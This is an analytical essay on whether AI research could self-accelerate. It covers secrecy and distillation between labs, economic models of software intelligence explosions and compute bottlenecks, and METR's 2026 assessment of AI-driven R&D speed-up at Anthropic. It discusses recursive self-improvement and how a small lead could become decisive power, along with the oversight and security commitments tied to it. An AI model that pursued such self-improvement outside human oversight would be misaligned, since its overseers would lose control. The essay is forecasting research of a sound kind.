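Competitors can learn about a company's discoveries most easily from its publications, and the company can prevent this by not publishing, as OpenAI did with o1. Secrecy is commercially attractive because a company gets less from paying for discoveries if it can't stop others from using them. Economists call the benefit to others a spillover, and *GATE* has an option in which investors ignore part of it and therefore spend too little on AI research.

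Staff are harder to contain. In July 2025 Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. A researcher who changes jobs can't take the code, but will remember which experiments worked and which didn't, and knowing the failures is just as useful. Employers can pay people to stay or tell each of them only part of the method. But most of these companies are in California, which doesn't enforce contracts that forbid joining a competitor.

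Rivals can also make the same discovery themselves. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained by similar trial and error. OpenAI had told neither company how o1 worked, but it had shown publicly that a model gets better with more of this training and more time to think. For a capable team, that may be the most valuable part of the secret. A leader can't fully prevent rediscovery unless it hides the result as well as the method. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers Z.ai's long experience as the simplest explanation of its success. The company dates from 2019 and its first GLM model from 2021.

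A shortage of chips can slow each of these channels, because a rival who knows an idea still needs chips to test it and to train a large model with it. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases because tighter American rules reduced its access to advanced chips. Followers may also start to hold back their own models. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

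### Distillation and the accusations about it

The remaining channel is distillation, which means training a model to imitate a better one. DeepSeek compared it with trial-and-error training, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47 percent on the mathematics competition when DeepSeek applied trial-and-error training to it directly, and 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's written solutions. According to Transformer, distillation lets smaller companies in effect multiply their compute severalfold.

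In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which its terms forbid. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained V3 on the output of OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by those models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies reject the wider claim that their progress comes from distillation.

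R1's reasoning is unlikely to have been simply copied from o1's, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Other teams also got the training method to work on their own. It is harder to judge how much distillation helped with everything else. This matters for forecasts because, if followers depend heavily on distillation, leaders can lengthen the lag by hiding their models' reasoning, blocking suspicious customers or not selling access. Anthropic described new defences in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning. If the lag stays the same despite these obstacles, distillation was probably not the main reason it was short.

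### What a lag is worth

A lag in months becomes a lead in efficiency once one knows the leader's rate of progress:

lead = (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years)

If a rival lags by four months, a leader whose efficiency triples each year is 3^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 times as efficient as the rival. The rival could make up for that with 40 percent more chips. If the leader's efficiency grows tenfold each year, it is 2.2 times as efficient, and if it grows a hundredfold, 4.6 times.

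To see when this would decide the contest, suppose a project owns a fifth of the world's AI compute and everyone else is the same number of months behind it in software. The project matches the rest of the world combined once its software is four times as efficient as theirs, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

| Lag | Lead at 3 times a year | At 10 times | At 100 times | Yearly growth at which a fifth of the compute equals the rest |
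|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | about 30,000 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 15 | 11 times |
| 352 days | 2.9 | 9.2 | 85 | 4.2 times |

The last column shows a sharp difference between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. If the other leading companies are seven weeks behind and own most of the remaining chips, the project needs an implausibly fast rate of progress. If everyone else is seven months behind, it needs 11 times a year, which is within the range of some estimates of progress today, though those estimates are partly about catching up, which is easier than leading. With a lead as long as GPT-4's, it needs a little over 4 times a year. So keeping secrets modestly better could help a project as much as dramatically speeding up its research.

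If the leader's growth rose from 3-fold to 100-fold a year, followers would have to cut their lag from four months to 29 days to keep the leader only 1.4 times ahead. They could do that only by speeding up nearly as much as the leader.

Open models have kept pace with the leading models so far. The leaders' scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. If open models had continued to improve at the old pace, they would have fallen behind by another 7 points a year, or about 14 by the spring of 2026. Instead, the average gap was 8 points in early 2026, compared with about 7 in the earlier estimate. But during this period the leaders sold access to nearly all their best models, and many useful ideas were public.

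The lead could grow if the leader's own AI caused the acceleration and nobody else could use it. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and makes its software 100 times as efficient in a year, while its followers make theirs 10 times as efficient. At the end of the year, the leader's software is about 14 times as efficient as theirs, and the lag has grown from four months to seven. The followers would by then have AI researchers as good as those the leader had seven months before, so they should speed up too. Whether they would speed up in time depends on how much faster AI researchers can make progress with the chips a company already has.

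## Automated research on a fixed stock of hardware

Suppose an AI company's systems take over all of its research, and the company can then use only the chips it already owns. If Hanson is right that hardware drives software innovation, progress should soon stall. A takeoff within months requires progress to continue on those chips, because nobody can build chip factories that quickly. No company has been in this position, so the evidence consists of economic models and of measurements from a period when people did the research and the stock of hardware kept growing.

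Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses the full automation of a leading company's research as its main example of a software feedback loop. AI could also speed up its own development by improving chip technology or producing more chips, but only the software loop could run its course before new hardware arrives.

### Better researchers against harder problems

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the AI twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest ideas are gone, but more researchers are available to write them.

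| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems get harder quickly** | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| **Problems get harder slowly** | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the bottom row, all the later doublings together take only six more months, so the model predicts infinite efficiency after eight months. A real system would reach physical limits before then. The pace of progress stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

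Economists express the same idea with a fuller version of the formula that METR applied to the NanoGPT contest:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

*A* is again the efficiency of the software, *R* is the research input, and *c* is a constant. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The new exponent, λ, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.

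Once AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. The equation then becomes

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, exceed 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1, this factor is 0.87 for *r* = 1.2 and 1.23 for *r* = 0.7.

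The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. Eth and Davidson set λ, rather than β, to 1, so with *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, compared with about six months in 2025. This is a guess, though not an absurd one, since training a leading model takes so much compute that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. With *r* = 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still become about 30 times as efficient in ten months. With *r* = 3, they would take 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

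### Estimates of *r*

One can estimate *r* from the past by counting how often efficiency doubled and how often the total research effort doubled. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If the total research effort doubled every 13 months or so, *r* is about 1.4. Epoch AI made such estimates for several fields, using the number of researchers as a measure of effort, and Eth and Davidson collect them:

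| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

They also make a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 4.

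Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out some of the progress. Improvements made after a model's main training could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware grew throughout the period and may have produced some of the gains attributed to researchers.

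The reduction seems reasonable. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study of language models found only about half as many doublings when compute stayed fixed, which would also cut *r* in half. But the resulting range runs from well below 1 to well above it, so the evidence does not show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The image-recognition estimate, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant in the table, has another limitation. It measures the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. *r* must also eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, though Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human level.

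### When ideas need testing

So far the only input to research has been thinking. But AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, and experiment compute does not grow when the hardware is fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this problem out and asks only whether AI labour can replace human labour. To include it, economists combine compute *K* and cognitive labour *L* in one measure of research input:

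*F* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1−*a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight of compute, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. If ρ is negative, compute sets a ceiling. With *K* = 1, the term *L*^ρ shrinks to nothing as *L* grows, so *F* can never exceed *a*^(1/ρ). For *a* = 0.5, extra labour speeds up research as follows:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
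|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI has argued that the maximum speedup may be small. One study of American manufacturing implies that ρ is about −0.4 for factory workers and machines. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AIs would make it only about six times as fast.

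Progress at the ceiling also slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the research input can no longer grow. With β = 1, software gains the same amount every month, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Suppose research at its present level would double the software's efficiency in six months. At the ceiling for ρ = −0.2, efficiency would be 33 times as high after six months but only 65 times as high after a year. At the ceiling for ρ = −0.5, it would be 9 times as high after a year.

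The ceiling also depends heavily on *a*, and there is no good reason to assume 0.5. If companies divide their money sensibly, *a* should be about the share of research spending that goes to compute. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests that *a* is about two thirds. The ceiling for ρ = −0.2 then falls from 32 to 8. But companies' compute has grown faster than their staff, so they may now have more chips than their researchers can use well. If *a* is 0.2, the ceiling with the same ρ is over 3,000.

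### One set of companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and compute replace each other in AI research itself. They describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), and work out what an explosion requires:

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ > 1) | *r* > 1 |
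| Intermediate (σ = 1) | *r* × (1 − weight of compute) > 1 |
| Hard (σ < 1) | Ideas get easier to find over time |

The last condition is implausible, because if it were true, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to salaries in this period, so the companies' choices are evidence of how far it can replace people. They bought so much more compute that the estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that a company uses about 28 percent more compute per employee when salaries rise 10 percent relative to compute prices. In this version of the estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and an explosion is possible.

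A second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. If researchers could replace experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards staff. They did not, and σ was estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

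The data are too poor to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and training compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The employee counts also include sales and office staff.

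### Davidson's reply

Davidson answers the objection about compute in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. In studies of factories, the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion could multiply cognitive labour by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

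He also expects research methods to adapt. In the short run, a factory with a fixed number of machines gains little from extra workers. Over decades, firms find ways to use the extra workers, and long-run estimates of ρ are close to zero. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days. They could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or work on methods that need little compute, such as better instructions for existing models.

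His most important argument is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability, so the number of experiments isn't fixed even if the hardware is. This only helps if small experiments are good enough. A company that always needs to test ideas at the size of its largest models gains no extra experiments, because it will use the better algorithm to make those models more capable.

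Davidson points out that the number of such large experiments the world could run fell over ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, since the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments. Individual discoveries also give mixed evidence, since small experiments would have revealed the transformer's advantage but not the better balance between model size and training text.

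Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He rejects lower values mainly because they would cap the research speed-up below about 30-fold, which seems implausible to him, though he admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap. He also says that the choice of value within his range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the difference, since at 1,000 times the labour, research is already three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

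He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. The 65-fold gain calculated above for ρ = −0.2 is far smaller, although it assumes that experiments don't come to need less compute. An explosion on the scale he describes would require ρ to be very close to zero, experiments to need much less compute, or the difficulty of finding new ideas to rise more slowly than β = 1 implies.

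### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Experiments on the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute later used to train DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a model.

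Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips, or more operations than the training of GPT-2 took. This supports Davidson's view that researchers can make a lot of progress with small experiments. But the figures leave out failed experiments, which can outnumber successful ones many times over, as in the NanoGPT contest. They also leave out later tests of whether an idea works on large models.

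The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also been rising by a factor of 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Barnett shows that falling chip prices explain only part of this rise. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025. Researchers may be using more compute because they have it, or because the discoveries that needed little are running out. Fixed hardware would hold back automated research much more in the second case.

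### Software that needs a bigger computer

Even if AI researchers could find every good algorithm without experiments, some algorithms might be useless on the computers they have. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. With *T* = 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing. If the company later doubles *T*, capability jumps to 400, because the better software is already there. A company with fixed hardware would therefore stall, while building up a stock of ideas that pay off when new chips arrive.

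Real algorithms are less extreme, but the gains from the transformer depended strongly on scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because they knew larger computers were coming. AIs with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for improvements that don't depend on scale, but nobody knows how many there are.

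A loop can also stall if AI can improve only part of the software. Suppose two necessary processes each use one unit of compute, and AI reduces the second's use to almost nothing. The total falls from two units to about one, and then progress stops until something improves the first process. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because it should be easier for AI to improve things it can check quickly, such as a program's speed, than things it can't, such as a new architecture.

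### The time it takes to go around the loop

Training a leading model takes months, and an improvement that requires retraining can't help with further research until the new model is ready. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model.

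That choice determines whether rounds of the loop get shorter, which is Ord's condition for growth towards infinity at a finite date. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but if each AI builds a successor, progress comes in steps. If each step takes two months, a year has only six steps, however large they become.

Growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at any date. One of Ord's examples is the equation d*I*/d*t* = *I* × log *I*, where *I* is capability. In equal periods, *I* would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This growth is explosive, but it is spread over several periods rather than concentrated at the end. Ord thinks growth of this kind is much more likely than most recent models imply. It would give the company's rivals and everyone else more time to react.

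### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the loop as it stands. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index for capability and multiply three numbers:

loop strength = returns to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points gained when log *A* rises by 1

They put the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The last number is about 6.5, so doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1, which requires each index point to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Over 4.5 points, that compounds to roughly a doubling, so software that is twice as efficient has to make research about twice as productive.

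Cunningham and colleagues take the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit of AI was still doubtful, so the gain is about 9 percent per point. This gives a loop strength of a bit under 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be increasing.

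The result depends a lot on how fast software is improving. If it improves by a factor of 10 a year, Anson Ho's best guess, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent. The loop would then already sustain itself if the fourfold figure were right. If software improves by a factor of 2 a year, the threshold would be 24 percent. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

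The writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he uses their model to estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With their other numbers, this would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since February 2025. That may be closer to the truth than a factor of four, because programmers can write code much faster without the company's research speeding up as much. But Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His estimate also describes a period when people still did much of the work, and the loop could become much stronger once AI can do the tasks that now limit it.

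### The same loop in every company

Hanson is right that neither of two identical companies gains on the other if the same loop runs in both. But if one starts earlier, *r* determines what happens to its lead. The table assumes that the leader starts a month before its rival, that the first doubling takes a month, that β = 1 and that neither company learns from the other:

| *r* | Leader's advantage after 1 month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
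|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2 times | 3.3 | 76 |

With a three-month head start, about the shortest lag Epoch AI has measured for open models, the leader in the bottom row would be about 3,600 times as efficient as its rival after seven months. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that a self-sustaining acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power. The rival could catch up if the loop died out, or if there were a hard ceiling on experiments, because the leader would reach the ceiling first and then slow down.

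A leader has a much harder time if its rivals work together, as with Davidson's trading countries. With hardware *K* and software efficiency *A*, the growth rate of a company's software is proportional to *K*^λ × *A*^(λ−β). Suppose the leader has a fifth of the world's AI hardware, and everyone else pools the other four fifths and shares all discoveries. The leader's software will improve faster than theirs only if it is already more than 4^(*r*/(*r*−1)) times as efficient.

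| *r* | Lead needed with a fifth of the hardware | Lead needed with 0.1 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No lead is enough | No lead is enough |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times | 10¹⁸ times |
| 2 | 16 times | 1 million times |
| 3 | 8 times | 32,000 times |

This strongly supports Hanson's argument about a small project, which would need an enormous lead before the loop could help it outgrow a cooperating world. But his argument depends heavily on that cooperation. If four companies, each the size of the leader, own the other four fifths of the hardware and keep their discoveries from one another, any lead will grow as long as *r* is above 1 and nothing leaks.

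Experiments that need little compute would not necessarily help a project with little hardware. Barnett concludes from his data that American limits on chip exports are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries have enough chips for the experiments. His conclusion is plausible while people have most of the ideas. Once AIs do the research, a project needs chips to run the AI researchers as well as their experiments, and one with a hundredth of the hardware can run only a hundredth as many of them.

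## Anthropic in 2026: a company sped up by its own models

Anthropic is the closest observed case of a project improving itself, though it has not handed its research over to AI and keeps buying more computing power. In 2026 it let outsiders look at its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from its own AI.

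### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, code statistics, staff numbers, internal surveys, and the amount Anthropic spent running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

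METR compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate of a twofold speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a right answer. The researchers disagreed among themselves and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. They are confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. They also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but they are not confident of this and changed their minds several times during the assessment.

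Anthropic employees told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions would probably soon matter more.

### From test scores to a speed-up

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The method comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In its simplest form,

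expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and one whose ability is two units higher should score 88 percent. Two models that took different tests can therefore be compared if other models took both tests.

To detect an acceleration, METR fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. For October 2025, the ratio is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic gained points about twice as fast after that date as before. But the scale's units are arbitrary, so twice as many points need not mean twice as much useful progress.

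Other estimates range widely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recalls two from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports how much METR's own result depends on the method. Toby Ord's objection appears in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the assessment by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

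| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, with different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Ord, allowing for a single jump | 1.4 times |

Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of the 19 points came from one unusually large run, the underlying pace was 14 points a year. This is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because training compute can follow its long-term trend and still increase in large steps.

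The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR's conclusion rests mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump after which the old pace resumed, although Ord's 1.4 would still be a considerable acceleration. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue for a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October.

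The index may overstate progress because it favours tasks that a computer can check. It may also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, but Rodriguez says AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, the simplest reading is that AI provides 0.8 of that increase. Without AI, its pace would be 1.2, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

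The timing fits, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part at first, possibly hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, though it doubts that these can explain why the acceleration has lasted. One Anthropic researcher described promising directions that emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Most of the NanoGPT records came from this kind of search.

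Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. That is bold, because the remaining work may be harder to automate and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

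Claude's 26 percent share of the work also cannot explain a doubling in speed. Even if Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would still take 74 percent as long, which is only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speedup must come from Claude helping with work that people still lead, which is what employees told METR.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If half of a project becomes 12 times as fast and the other half stays the same, the whole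 project becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

Earlier surveys had drawn similar criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey offered little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes a later survey because Anthropic did not explain what it had asked or how long people took to answer. Cunningham and colleagues used that fourfold figure to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

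Code statistics avoid relying on self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. But he assumes that each line is as valuable as before and that the code is no more verbose, and others at METR disagree.

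### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR concedes that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

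Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap". He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

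Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. It has set a threshold, which it will reach when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

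METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later accepted that it had crossed the threshold, in a filing for its public share offering, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

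Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its speedup. It was about to sell shares and would benefit from looking fast, but admitting that it had crossed the threshold would put it under pressure to meet expensive security commitments. Its agreement with METR is therefore useful but not independent confirmation. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he came away convinced.

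### Steady growth in compute is still growth

METR did not find that Anthropic sped up without extra hardware. It found only that training compute had not begun to grow *faster*. Suppose, as earlier estimates for the industry suggest, that training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold. That gives about 2 doublings a year from hardware and 1.6 from software. If the index follows the total, and hardware still provides 2 doublings, software must provide all of the acceleration:

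| Overall speed-up | Doublings a year from hardware | Doublings a year from software | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 1.4 times | 2 | 3.0 | 8 times |
| 2 times | 2 | 5.2 | 36 times |
| 3 times | 2 | 8.8 | about 430 times |

Doubling the overall pace would thus require software to improve more than three times as fast as before. Such a large increase is one reason to take the lower estimates seriously, though a 36-fold yearly gain is still within Anson Ho's range of 2 to 50 times. With METR's 80 percent, AI alone would have more than doubled the pace of software progress, a larger effect than Naam's estimate implies. But hardware would still provide over a quarter of the doublings, so the calculation gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky.

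Training compute also doesn't include the chips that run Anthropic's AI researchers and their experiments. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute for their own AIs as outsiders do.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, raises the usual objection that the computing time experiments need limits how much research can speed up. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back within a year. But Anthropic expects to keep adding chips during that year, so METR's finding may not hold if the supply stopped growing, as it would in a takeoff within weeks.

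### A tiny share of the world, a larger share of AI

By most measures, Anthropic has only the tiny fraction of the world's resources that Hanson's argument assumes. Even if it spent $100 billion a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of world output. A staff of 5,000 would be about one in 700,000 of the world's workers. (Both numbers are illustrations, not reported figures.)

Anthropic's share of AI compute is much larger. In October 2025, Amazon said it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. One Trainium2 performs about two thirds as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100, so a million of them equal roughly 670,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at that time were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Anthropic also announced a deal that October for up to a million of Google's TPUs, with over a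 gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

Amazon's chips alone would thus have given Anthropic about 4 percent of the world's AI compute. With Google's chips included, 5 to 10 percent seems plausible for 2026. This estimate is rough because the chips arrive gradually and the world's stock is also growing quickly. That share falls between those of the two projects considered earlier, which had 0.1 and 20 percent. Anthropic is larger than the small team that Hanson finds so implausible, but still far smaller than the rest of the AI industry.

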